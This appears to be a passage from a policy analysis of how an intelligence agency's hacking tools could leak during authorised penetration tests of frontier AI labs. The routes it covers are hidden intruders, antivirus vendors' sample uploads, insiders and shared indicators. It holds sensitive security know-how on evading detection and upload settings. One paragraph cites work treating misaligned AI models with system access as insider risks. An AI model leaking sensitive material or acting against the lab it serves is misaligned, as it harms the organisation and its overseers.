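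An intruder who controls a computer or storage server can copy any exploit the testers leave on its disk, rather than having to reconstruct it. The file may be unreadable, however. SecurityWeek reports that researchers investigating an incident at a Chinese government organisation in 2013 found a backdoor now called Bvp47. They recognised it as the work of a top-tier group but could not fully analyse it without a private key, which appeared only in the Shadow Brokers' leaks of 2016 and 2017. An encrypted file that an intruder cannot read today can become readable years later if the key leaks.

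An agency can also tie a tool to one machine. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes an implant called GrayFish, which computes its decryption key from an identifier unique to the Windows folder of the infected computer. Someone who finds only a copy of the encrypted code cannot decrypt it. This offers much less protection against an intruder with full control of the infected computer, who can also read the identifier.

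Some tools run only in memory and are never written to disk. DoublePulsar, for example, disappears when the machine restarts, so a thief has to copy the memory while the tool is running. The copied code is readable, because a processor cannot run code that is still encrypted. For this kind of theft, an intruder is most dangerous on the server that manages a lab's virtual machines, because a copy of a running virtual machine can include its memory.

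Many intruders would learn about a test without obtaining the tools used in it. A foreign service with access to an email account could learn that a test had taken place, when, and perhaps how the testers got in. Even an intruder on the same machine as the testers may learn no more than this. In 2016, the hacking group ScarCruft planted attacks on a website that another group, DarkHotel, had hacked some weeks earlier. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu thought ScarCruft might have observed DarkHotel's attacks there. But ScarCruft's exploit came from already known samples of commercial spyware, so if it learned anything from DarkHotel, it was probably just that the site was useful.

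### The Magnet of Threats

When several services have infected the same machine, one intruder can also lead investigators to another. Researchers first discovered the Equation Group, which had been active since at least 2001, in this way. Kaspersky describes a computer in the Middle East, nicknamed the Magnet of Threats by its researchers, that was infected with Regin, an advanced spying platform, and with malware from four other groups, including Turla. While analysing the Regin infection, the researchers found a module that belonged to none of the five. It led them to a large Equation platform, and by comparing code and control servers they found five more families of the group's malware.

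Guerrero-Saade and Raiu use the case to argue that a reckless intruder endangers a careful one, because it attracts an incident response team that then finds traces of everyone else on the machine. The case fits their argument only loosely, since Regin was far from reckless. It was enough that Kaspersky could already recognise Regin and had a reason to examine the computer closely. Microsoft sees the same danger for Turla, because the group whose access Turla borrows may set off alerts that also expose Turla.

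In a lab, either the foreign service or the testers could expose the other. A foreign service's clumsy implant might trigger an investigation while the testers' tools were still on the machine, and the lab's staff, or a security firm they had hired, would find both. The agency would then have lost its tools to a defender rather than to the rival service, though the defender may pass them on (see "How a lab's detection software can pass tools to its vendor"). The test might instead set off an alarm that exposes the foreign service, which would greatly benefit the lab even if the agency lost a tool.

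The two sides might also notice each other before any defender does. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe how an advanced service can equip its implant to look for other services' tools, to protect its own access and to learn from them. "Searching the lab for intruders before a test" covers the NSA's checks of this kind. A service that finds a rival's tool can remove it, withdraw, or stay and watch. Staying risks exposure, but an intruder that had spent years getting into a frontier lab might well accept that risk to see a rival's best tools.

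### How far a lab resembles these cases

If Lechtik and Grossman are right about Buckeye, China recorded the attack on its own networks. A network's owner can put sensors on every link, keep recordings for months and take machines away for examination, without having to hide any of it. Chinese organisations have published accounts of NSA attacks from the victims' side. In *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), inversecos collects several of these accounts and warns that independent sources have not verified them.

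An intruder in a lab would have few of these advantages. The lab owns the network and is cooperating with the agency, while the intruder sees only the machines it has reached. Full recordings of traffic or memory take up a lot of space, and sending them out of the network could give the intruder away. The intruder came for source code, email and model weights, so it has probably set its implants to collect those, and they would miss an exploit that passed through memory for a few seconds.

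CERT-EU thought it plausible that Buckeye found DoublePulsar on a victim that both groups had hacked, and APT31 may have captured EpMe on a third party's network. Either case would closely resemble one hidden intruder copying another's tools inside a lab, but the public evidence does not show that either happened. The better-known cases differ. Turla took the Iranians' code from the Iranians' own systems, and the NSA recovered its rival's zero-day from intercepted traffic. Many services occupied the same computer in the Magnet of Threats case, but Kaspersky's account does not mention any of them copying from another. An agency planning a test would be right to treat capture by a hidden intruder as feasible, but it could not cite a confirmed example.

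In other ways, a lab test would be easier to capture than an operation abroad. An agency doesn't warn a foreign ministry before attacking it, but a live test requires the lab's consent, so executives, lawyers and security staff will exchange messages about it, possibly weeks ahead. A foreign service that reads their email could prepare to record the right machines at the right time. Buckeye presumably could not do this. The lab may also keep more detailed records than usual to learn from the attack. An intruder could steal those records instead of making its own, and could also steal the report the testers write afterwards on how they got in.

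### The conditions for capture

For a hidden intruder to come away with a usable tool, all of the following have to hold:

1. The testers use something that is still secret. A rival gains little from recording a publicly known exploit.
2. The intruder has access while the tool is present, or arrives later and finds what is left of it in files, backups or stored recordings.
3. Its access covers a computer the tool runs on, a link it crosses or a server that controls it.
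4. It copies the right data before the data disappears.
5. It can read the copy, either because nothing encrypts the tool at that point or because it also has the key.
6. It gets the copy out of the network before anyone stops it.
7. Its engineers recognise what they have and are able to reuse or rebuild it.

Buckeye must have met some version of all these conditions, and a competent service would expect to meet several of them easily. Its engineers routinely recognise unusual exploits, and a small file is easy to smuggle out among a company's normal traffic. The hardest parts for the intruder are probably being in the right place and recording at the right time. The agency influences both by choosing where the test runs and how many people know the date.

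The earlier illustration put the chance of an intruder who could watch the test at about 10%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an intruder records the right data half the time, and that half of those recordings lead to a usable tool. The chance of losing the tool in one test is then

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If the intruder has read about the test in advance and succeeds nine times out of ten at each of these two steps, the chance rises to about 8%. Keeping the date secret could therefore matter as much as the choice of tool. Secrecy also has a much smaller downside for the agency, because telling fewer people does not make the test less realistic.

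Now suppose the agency takes the same exploit to five labs, roughly the number that Banerjee and Aarne's proposed programme could reach in its second year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that a rival captures the exploit at least once is

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%,

and with forewarned intruders it is about 34%. If the agency instead took a different exploit to each lab, it would still have a 12% chance of losing at least one, but each exploit would face only the 2.5% risk of a single test.

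## How a lab's detection software can pass tools to its vendor

Even without a hidden intruder, a lab's own security products may send a copy of an agency's tool to their vendor. Large companies commonly install detection software on their computers and servers. It records what programs do, flags suspected attacks and usually reports to its vendor. The vendor can compare activity across many customers, which helps it catch attacks that no single customer would recognise, perhaps including an agency's.

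### From a running program to a new rule

A tester might copy an implant onto an engineer's Windows laptop and run it. If the lab uses Microsoft's Defender Antivirus, the software first checks the file on the laptop, using small machine-learning models and rules about known malware and suspicious behaviour. If those checks are inconclusive, it sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud, which often returns a result within milliseconds. According to Microsoft, the description can include the file's hashes (short fingerprints computed from its contents), the program that started it, the internet addresses it contacted and any attempt to inject code into another program. The description alone could therefore reveal the address of the server controlling the implant.

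If the cloud service still can't classify the file, it can request a copy. By default, Defender sends "safe" samples without asking anyone. "Safe" means that the file is of a type that rarely contains personal information, such as .exe or .dll. Windows implants are often files of these types, so a default that protects an employee's documents would still send an agency's implant to Microsoft. Microsoft's systems then scan the file, run it in a controlled environment and use machine learning to classify it.

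Falcon, the main product of the American security company CrowdStrike, relies more on records of activity. University of Illinois' *Endpoint Security, CrowdStrike Falcon, FAQ* describes how Falcon records which programs run on the university's computers, which files they read or write and which network connections they make, and sends these records to CrowdStrike's cloud. An ordinary workstation sends about one megabyte a day and a busy server about five, which is enough for descriptions but not for copies of most files. CrowdStrike uses automatic matching and machine learning to look for attacks, and staff in its operations centre also review records for them.

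An implant that runs only in memory leaves no file for the detection software to upload, but the software may still record the commands the implant's operators type and the programs they start. The vendor could then learn an agency's methods without obtaining any of its code.

Once a vendor decides something is malicious, it can update its products to recognise it elsewhere. CrowdStrike describes its platform as "crowd-sourced" and uses data from each customer to warn and protect the others, without telling them which customer the data came from.

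### What vendors keep and what a customer can switch off

The business version of Microsoft's product, Defender for Endpoint, collects records of files, running programs, network connections and changes to Windows settings. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days in storage reserved for each customer, and the customer's analysts can run detailed searches over the last 30 days. The University of Illinois says its CrowdStrike records are kept for 90 days. If investigators learn in March what an implant looks like, 180 days of records could show where it ran the previous September. The security consultant Appel notes that Microsoft's support staff can shorten the period to as little as 30 days, but this would not affect a file that the vendor had already analysed.

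A lab can also set Defender to ask before sending samples, or never to send them. Defender will still send descriptions of anything it detects, and the lab loses "block at first sight", which can stop a new file from opening until the cloud service has analyzed it. Turning off cloud protection leaves only the computer's own analysis. Separate settings control the files that Defender collects during automated investigations and those that the lab's own analysts request. Microsoft warns that customers can easily confuse these settings, so a lab that changed only one of them might wrongly believe it had stopped all uploads.

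A lab has different choices with other products. CrowdStrike disables uploads of quarantined and unknown files in the version of Falcon it offers employees for their home computers, so Falcon can evidently run without those uploads. The sensors described in Cybereason's *Endpoint Data Collection* do not collect the contents of files, although analysts can search for files on a machine.

The contract matters as well as the settings. Under CrowdStrike's standard terms, most data from a customer's computers is the customer's confidential information, but "Threat Actor Data" is not. That category covers malicious code, commands and techniques "potentially related to unauthorized third parties". The terms also deny confidentiality to a broader category of machine-generated data, which includes executable files, scripts and processes, whoever ran them. A lawyer could therefore achieve little by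 arguing that testers with the lab's permission are not unauthorised. Neither category includes information that identifies the customer, so the terms protect the lab's anonymity but offer the agency no comparable protection for its tool.

These terms apply only if the customer hasn't negotiated different ones. The University of Illinois, for example, says its contract makes the collected information university property. Microsoft treats every file sample as customer data and stores it in the region and for the period the customer chooses. But a vendor can keep its promises about who owns a file and where it is stored and still learn to recognise that file.

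### The Kaspersky upload of 2014

The best-documented case of this kind involves the Russian company Kaspersky and the NSA-linked Equation Group. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's side. By September 2014, its researchers had been studying the group for about six months and had written signatures for its tools. Some were silent signatures, which report a match to the company without alerting the user. One of these matched almost 1.5 million times that month, and the company says several of its test signatures produced many false alarms.

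On 11 September, Kaspersky's product detected Equation malware on a home computer in the United States. The computer's internet address apparently belonged to a provider's pool for the Baltimore area, near the NSA's headquarters. The user had a consumer version of the software, with cloud reporting and automatic sample submission turned on, according to the company's preliminary findings. Over the following weeks, the product detected 37 different files connected with the Equation group. The files' locations suggested that one of the group's developers had plugged in removable drives.

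The software automatically uploaded the files it detected, including a compressed archive. In the archive, an analyst found known and unknown Equation tools, what looked like their source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. Although the documents matched no signature, the software sent them because they were in the same archive as the malware. If testers stored their whole toolkit in one archive on a lab's server, a match on a single old component could send the vendor all of it.

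The analyst told the chief executive, who had the archive deleted. Kaspersky (2017) says that this happened within days, that it shared the archive with no third party, and that it now requires its analysts to delete any classified material they collect by accident. But it kept the individual malware files to improve its products. Even if the company's account is accurate, the Equation Group lost working tools to a foreign vendor without any attack. Because silent signatures raise no alert, testers also can't assume that a tool has stayed private just because no one saw an alert.

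The same computer also had an unrelated infection. On the night of 4 October, the user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor called Mokes. Kaspersky infers that the user had switched off its product, which would otherwise have blocked the installation. Once it was running again, the product detected Mokes and blocked its attempts to contact a control server. Criminals had been able to buy Mokes on Russian underground forums since 2011, and the registration for the control servers listed a Chinese name and an address in Hunan, but neither fact identifies who was using it. Within two months, the product also flagged 121 other pieces of malware unconnected with the Equation Group.

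Kaspersky argues that unknown outsiders could therefore have taken the classified files directly from the computer. This is plausible and convenient for the company, because it would explain how Russian intelligence might have obtained the files without Kaspersky's help. The company has no evidence that anyone used the backdoor to copy them, and cannot say how long it was active.

### The dispute over Russian use

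The press accounts are much more damaging to Kaspersky. Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017) reprints a New York Times story based on anonymous current and former officials. They said that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes, and had taken classified documents from an NSA employee who kept them on his home computer. Israeli intelligence, which had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014, saw the searches and gave the NSA screenshots and other evidence. Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* notes that the Washington Post also reported the Israeli access.

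Kaspersky has acknowledged the break-in, which it found in mid-2015. Its report called the malware Duqu 2.0 and did not say which country was responsible. Kaspersky's founder later said that the people responsible had "offices North of Tel-Aviv", according to *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017).

Kaspersky denies any part in the Russian searches. It checked its signature databases and found no signatures that looked for American classification markings. It also argues that competitors and other researchers regularly analyze its signatures and would have noticed one. It did find a 2015 signature containing the word "secret", which an analyst had written to detect a spying program that searched for files with such names. Kaspersky suggests that a spy watching the analyst's screen might have misunderstood the signature. Such a mistake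 could explain a misleading screenshot, but the press accounts describe the Israeli evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

The two sides may not be describing the same event. DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017), summarising the Wall Street Journal report, dates the theft to 2015 and attributes the lapse to an NSA contractor, not an employee. Kaspersky found only the 2014 incident and thinks the journalists' sources confused the dates. The New York Times account does not establish whether anyone at Kaspersky helped. Russian intelligence could have exploited the product without the company's knowledge, or placed its own people inside the company.

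Planners can learn from the case without settling this dispute. Kaspersky itself says that its software uploaded the tools, and the software was working as designed. The claim that Russian intelligence then benefited is more serious but less well documented in public, since it relies on statements from anonymous officials and evidence that nobody outside government can examine.

### Why a trusted domestic vendor is still a route

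In September 2017 the US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. An American lab would probably use an American vendor, which greatly reduces the risk that a hostile government could order the vendor to hand over a tool. But the vendor would still have the data, and a rival could try to steal it.

The Israeli operation is a precedent for a foreign service breaking into a security vendor. The intruders seemed most interested in Kaspersky's research on state hackers, including the Equation Group and the British operation behind Regin. They broke in during 2014 and stayed until mid-2015. The archive arrived in autumn 2014, so they may have been in the network at the time, but no public account indicates whether they saw it. A foreign service with the same access to an American vendor could avoid the hardest parts of capturing a tool inside a lab, because the vendor's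 software would already have found the file, copied it and marked it as suspicious. The NSA has itself exploited antivirus software in its operations abroad.

A vendor's employees can also leak information. Paganini (2025), in *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*, reports that CrowdStrike fired a worker who had shared pictures of his screen, which a criminal group then posted on Telegram. CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems and its customers remained protected. A picture of a screen doesn't contain a working exploit, but it could show a server address or the commands used in a test. A spy employed by the vendor might be able to take more.

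Some of the vendor's other customers can also get files. Dell's *What is the CrowdStrike Falcon Platform* describes MalQuery, a CrowdStrike service that lets security professionals search more than 3.5 billion files. CrowdStrike's terms also provide for giving customers malware samples. No public evidence shows that a file from an authorised test has reached customers this way, but a foreign intelligence service could subscribe through a front company and search for one.

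Most customers would receive only a new detection rule, but that can be enough to expose a tool. Kaspersky has said that outsiders take its signatures apart, and the same applies to other vendors. A rival that did so would learn which features identify the tool and could then search its own networks for them. The agency might lose an operation even if no rival did this, because a foreign ministry it was spying on might use the same product. The product would update itself, find the agency's implant and remove it. This is probably the most likely loss through a vendor, since it doesn't require a spy, a leak or any special interest in the lab.

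The consequences of passing an exploit to a vendor depend partly on who the vendor is. Microsoft makes both Defender and Windows, so it could fix an unknown Windows flaw if its analysts recognised one in a sample. Microsoft also gives some security companies early details of flaws, sometimes with demonstration code. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft restricted Chinese companies' access after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of hacks. "How shared indicators spread the means of detecting a tool" describes what happens when information spreads beyond a vendor's customers.

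### Keeping the data in the lab

The simplest remedy is to turn off cloud analysis during the test. The tools then stay in the lab, but the testers face weaker defences than a real attacker would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they use 15 machines and that the software normally has a 10% chance of catching them on each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them at least once is

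1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

If the software catches the testers only 4% of the time on each machine when it works alone, the chance of catching them at all falls to about 46%. They would then escape notice more than half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time under the lab's normal defences. The lab might spend money fixing a weakness that the test had created. Turning detection down makes the lab look less safe than it is. An agency that withholds its best exploits causes the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Turning detection down also helps any real attacker who is in the network during the test, which could last for months.

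A lab could instead stop only the file uploads and let the software keep sending descriptions. This would weaken detection less, though the lab would lose the "block at first sight" feature. The vendor would not receive the code of an exploit or implant, but would still get hashes and server addresses, which an agency can change fairly easily. The vendor might also learn something about the testers' methods, which are harder to change. This seems a reasonable compromise for a team using new servers and a disposable implant.

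Another option is an agreed exclusion, which makes the software ignore a particular file, folder or machine. The rest of the network keeps its normal protection, but the lab does not learn whether it would have noticed the excluded tool, which may be one of the main things it wanted to know. Anyone who can read the settings can also see where the tool is, and if staff forget to remove the exclusion after the test, a real attacker can use the gap.

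The lab and the agency could also negotiate an agreement with the vendor. The software would run normally, but the vendor would let only a few vetted employees see the test data, delete it afterwards and make no new detection rules from it. This is the most realistic option, because the testers still have to get past the full product. However, another company learns about the test and has to separate the test's traces from those of any real attack happening at the same time. The vendor's other customers also remain unprotected if a rival already has the same exploit. The agreement would not protect the data from an intruder in the vendor's network, and the agency would have to trust the vendor to delete the data, just as outsiders have to trust Kaspersky's account of the archive.

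Isolating the network removes the connection to the vendor. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits connections between a lab's most sensitive network and the outside world, so detection software there could not report to a vendor's cloud. New detection rules would have to pass screening in a separate staging area before reaching the network, so they would arrive later, and the lab's own analysts would have to do much of the vendor's usual work. If the lab operates this way every day, however, isolation does not make the test less realistic, because a real attacker would face the same defences.

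Few labs could use this remedy soon. The draft aims to make such security possible by 2028 or 2029. A lab could build an isolated network only for the test, but it would then be testing a replica, and Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that replicas are realistic enough even for their model-poisoning tests. A test on an isolated network would also leave out the laptops, email accounts and outside services through which an attacker might first get in.

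The SL5 draft would also make the agency's choice of tools harder. Computers in the part of the network that holds the model weights would run only software that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed. An ordinary implant would not start there, so the testers would probably need one of the rare exploits they most want to protect. They could use it without a vendor receiving a copy, but the lab would still have its own recordings of the attack, which some of its employees could read (see "Exposure through insiders").

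## Exposure through insiders

An employee who can already read the lab's recordings of an attack can pass them on without breaking into anything. Some people at the lab's suppliers and in the agency itself are in a similar position. These insiders could give a rival anything from the date of the test to a working exploit.

### Who would hold what

A few people at the lab have to know about the test beforehand, because somebody must consent on the lab's behalf. These would probably be senior executives, a lawyer and the head of security. They would have the dates, the list of systems the testers may attack and, afterwards, the report on how the testers got in. None of this has to include an exploit, but the dates would help a hidden intruder prepare.

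The lab's security team could obtain the tool itself, perhaps without realising what it was. Analysts investigating an alert can copy suspicious files and memory from a laptop and search network traffic records. If they collect the testers' implant, a complete copy could be on an evidence server within an hour. It may stay there for years, because companies have good reason to keep material from serious incidents. Anyone with access to that server could copy it, including people who joined the company long after the test.

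Labs also rent computing power and space from other companies. An administrator at a cloud provider may be able to copy a virtual machine's disk or memory, and a data-centre technician can steal a failed drive that still has files on it. Encryption limits what they can read. Few of them would know about a test, but one who already worked for a foreign intelligence service might routinely copy material for the service's engineers to sort through.

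The testers have the original tool, and perhaps its source code, instructions and keys. So do the colleagues who wrote it or the company that sold it to the agency. These insiders could give a rival a tool it can use the same day, whereas an analyst who captures a running exploit still has to work out what it does.

An AI model can also be an insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat models with access to sensitive systems as insider risks, and point out that most existing insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person. They are writing about government agencies, but a frontier lab may well let its own models read security alerts. A model could expose a tool by mistake, for example by pasting part of an implant into a bug report that hundreds of employees can open.

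### Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding, a software engineer. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains large models, which gave him access to confidential information about their chips and software. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment, which alleges that he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He allegedly got the files past Google's leak-prevention software by copying material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building.

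In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages while discussing a senior job at one Chinese company and founding another, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret counts stood, and the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

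In this case, an engineer removed files from a large and experienced technology company for almost a year without hacking anything. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained agent in the same job could presumably have done at least as well.

The Ding case does not show that an insider at a lab has stolen a government tool. Ding took Google's own designs, and the judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex (2026). He also took documents of a kind he used in his work, whereas the traces of a test would mostly be on the security team's servers, which an engineer like him might not be able to open. His method of moving material through a notes application would work for a test report or printed source code, but would be awkward for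 a compiled implant. A thief who takes a little at a time would also have very little chance to copy an exploit that is in the network for one afternoon, though a copy on the evidence server could be there for the whole year.

### Peter Williams

The closest known case to the loss an agency would fear involved an insider at a supplier of hacking tools. Peter Williams, who had earlier worked for Australia's counterpart to the NSA, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for governments. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and select allies, and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026 to just over seven years in prison, according to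 the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Trenchant's secure network had no connection to the internet. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams had "super user" access to it and copied the code onto a portable device. In October 2024, the FBI warned the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Williams oversaw the internal inquiry, and the company fired one of his subordinates. He kept selling after he discovered that a broker in South Korea was offering some of the same code. He sent the Russians an eighth component days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

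Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Trenchant needed no government permission to sell them. But Williams told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, and he acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of the United States and Australia.

Trenchant may have been the source of another leak. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, two former employees said Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, an iPhone hacking toolkit used by Russian government spies and later by Chinese criminals. Nobody has publicly established how Coruna leaked, so the leak can't be attributed to Williams.

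Insiders already put an agency's hacking tools at risk without any AI lab being involved. They include the people who make the tools and, in one case, a person who took Equation Group files home in 2014. A live test adds to this risk, so an agency should ask by how much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people in the agency and its suppliers can copy a particular exploit, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5.8%. A test then leaves copies within reach of 15 lab employees, each five times as likely to leak because the agency has not vetted them. The total rises to

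1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰ × 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 0.072, or about 7.2%.

The lab increases the risk by about a quarter. But if the agency guards the exploit so closely that only 30 of its own people can copy it, the same 15 outsiders raise the risk from 0.6% to 2.1%, more than tripling it. The argument that "insiders are everywhere" is therefore a fair reply to an agency that won't bring its widely shared tools, but a poor one when applied to the few tools it guards most closely.

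### Classified tools and uncleared staff

In the United States, people may see classified information only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Many people at a frontier lab will not have a clearance, which involves a background investigation and normally requires US citizenship. If testers run a classified exploit on the lab's server and the security team saves a copy, the team has classified material that it isn't allowed to see, on a computer that isn't approved to store it. An agency that accidentally puts secrets on the wrong computer in its own offices can trace the copies and wipe the machine. That would be much harder at a private company whose analysts think they are preserving evidence of a crime.

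The agency could arrange clearances for a few analysts to handle the evidence, but they could not tell uncleared colleagues everything they had learned, and those colleagues might be the ones who had to fix the weakness. The agency could also use an unclassified exploit. If Williams's lawyer was right, some very valuable exploits are unclassified, so using one would solve the legal problem without making a leak any less damaging.

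A security clearance does not guarantee that an insider can be trusted, either. Williams stole from a contractor that the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes as "cleared". Pistillo and colleagues' list of past insiders includes Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, both contractors with access to highly classified information.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a private substitute for clearances. It assigns every job at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of model weights at level 5. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and at levels 4 and 5 the lab also interviews candidates and their referees. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

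Staff obligations also increase with level. Staff at the first two levels sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. Level 3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 staff must give notice of travel and get a second person's approval for some operations. Level 5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only level 5 staff may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

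Several of these rules cover things Ding did, since he had roles at two Chinese companies and allegedly spent five months in China during the thefts. But a duty to report foreign contacts works mainly on people who follow rules, and according to the indictment Ding was already breaking his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct. The two-person rule is stronger because it doesn't depend on any one person's honesty. If Trenchant had required a second person whenever someone copied code from its network, Williams would have needed an accomplice.

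The draft's levels also replace government clearances inside the lab, so an NSA operator with the highest US clearance would count as a visitor during a test. If the test included work in the protected rooms, a lab employee would have to accompany the operator and log everything he or she did, unless the lab made an exception.

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. They leave open whether it is enough, or whether labs need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. It probably isn't enough for an agency about to run its best exploit. A company can check only the records that private bodies may lawfully see, and a foreign service would try to keep a recruit's ties out of those records. The scheme's levels also reflect a job's access to models and critical infrastructure, not to captured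 attack tools. A lab could therefore follow the draft scheme and still give the analysts who run its evidence server less scrutiny than the agency would want.

### How many people to tell

The obvious remedy is to tell very few people about the test. In the earlier illustration, a hidden intruder had a 2.5% chance of capturing a usable tool, or about 8% if it knew of the test in advance. Suppose each person who knows the date has a 1% chance of letting it reach the intruder, through betrayal, carelessness or a hacked mailbox. If five people know, the chance of a leak is about 5% and the risk to the tool is about 2.8%. If 40 people know, those figures rise to about a third and 4.4%.

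Everyone who doesn't know about the test will treat the attack as real. A good security team would copy the disks and memory of every affected machine and save logs that would otherwise expire. It might also call in an outside firm and the FBI, and send them what it found (see "How shared indicators spread the means of detecting a tool"). The lab should want its team to respond this way, but the response can expose the tool to many more people than the agency excluded by keeping the test date secret.

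In the earlier example of detection software, a lab with normal defences had a 79% chance of catching the testers. If one in 20 of the resulting investigations leaks enough to compromise the tool, the risk is about 4%. Limiting the people who know to five, instead of 40, reduced the risk by only 1.6 percentage points. Secrecy about the date can therefore add more risk than it removes, although these figures are invented and secrecy could easily be safer if, say, the lab rarely called in outsiders.

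Briefing the whole security team would control the evidence, but the lab could not learn whether the team would have noticed the attack. It would be better to brief only one senior member, whom red teams often call a trusted agent. This person lets colleagues investigate as usual and steps in only when evidence is about to leave the company. Experienced analysts may guess the reason when their manager tells them not to call the usual outside firm, but by then they have already detected the attack.

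The greater danger is that the trusted agent mistakes a real intruder for the testers and calls off the response. The testers can guard against this by giving the agent a running record of which machines they have touched and when. An intruder who obtained that record would know where to look for the tools, so it shouldn't be on the lab's network.

Seniority is a poor basis for choosing who does this job, since the thief at Trenchant was the general manager. Briefing a second person from a different department would make it harder for one dishonest manager to divert the evidence, but it would add about one percentage point to the chance that the date leaks, based on the figures above.

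## How shared indicators spread the means of detecting a tool

A lab analyst who believes an attack is real will usually want to warn others. The warning may leave out the tool itself and contain only a few indicators, which are traces that let others recognise the same intrusion. Like a vendor's new detection rule, these can be enough to make the tool too easy to detect for further use.

### From file hashes to behaviour

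In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators in a "pyramid of pain", based on how much trouble they cause an attacker once defenders use them. File hashes are at the bottom because an agency can send each target a slightly different file, so a shared hash often matches nothing outside the network where analysts found it. Server addresses and domain names are slightly more trouble to replace. Above them are the traces a tool leaves as it works, such as the name of a file it creates or an odd pattern in its network traffic. The attacker's methods are at the top.

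Some of the most durable traces are programmers' habits. In August 2016, Kaspersky linked the Shadow Brokers' files to the Equation Group partly through one such habit. Most programmers add a certain constant when implementing RC5 and RC6, two common encryption methods, but the Equation Group's code subtracted a different constant to get the same result. More than 300 of the leaked files did this too. Changing every file's hash would not have removed the subtraction.

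A single rule that detects behaviour can expose implants that nobody outside the agency has seen, including those in operations unrelated to the lab, so sharing one harms the agency far more than sharing a hash. Such rules also produce more false alarms, because system administrators do many of the same things as intruders. Suppose a rule wrongly flags one machine in 10,000. A security company with 50 million customer machines would get 5,000 false alarms and might drop the rule. A foreign ministry with 20,000 machines would get two, which its staff could check in an afternoon. The indicators that harm an agency most may therefore be very useful to a rival's counterintelligence service but of limited use to the public.

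### The path of one alert

Suppose an analyst finds an unfamiliar program on the server that builds a lab's software. The detection software may already have sent a copy to its vendor. The analyst looks up the file's hash on VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through dozens of security products, and finds no record of it. The lookup doesn't share the program itself, but the quickest way for the analyst to learn what the program does is to upload it.

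VirusTotal shares uploaded files with the makers of security products. Paying subscribers can also download files and write rules that alert them when a matching file arrives. A subscriber with a rule for the Equation Group's encryption quirk could have a copy of a new tool within minutes of its upload. Deleting the file later would not remove the copies others had downloaded.

Intelligence agencies use VirusTotal. In June 2023 an employee of the service accidentally uploaded part of its customer list to the site, and press reports said the list included accounts at the NSA and US Cyber Command. Cyber Command has also uploaded foreign hackers' malware there since 2018 so that security companies can learn to detect it. The command evidently believes that publishing a tool hurts the tool's owner, and publishing the command's own tools would hurt it too.

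The lab might also send the hash, the server address and a description of the program's behaviour to a group of other AI companies. Their analysts load these indicators into detection systems and perhaps find a second case. One of them writes a signature and passes it to a security company, which publishes a report. Antivirus makers in Russia and China can also read the report, and their customers may have the signature within a week or two. Meserole (below) expects AI to speed up this process, since models can quickly write detection rules for new attack techniques.

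### Searching old records

Defenders can also search old data for a new indicator. The clearest example followed the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network software. FireEye, an American security company, exposed the backdoor on 13 December 2020. Infected computers had been looking up internet names under a single domain, and each name contained a coded form of the victim's network name.

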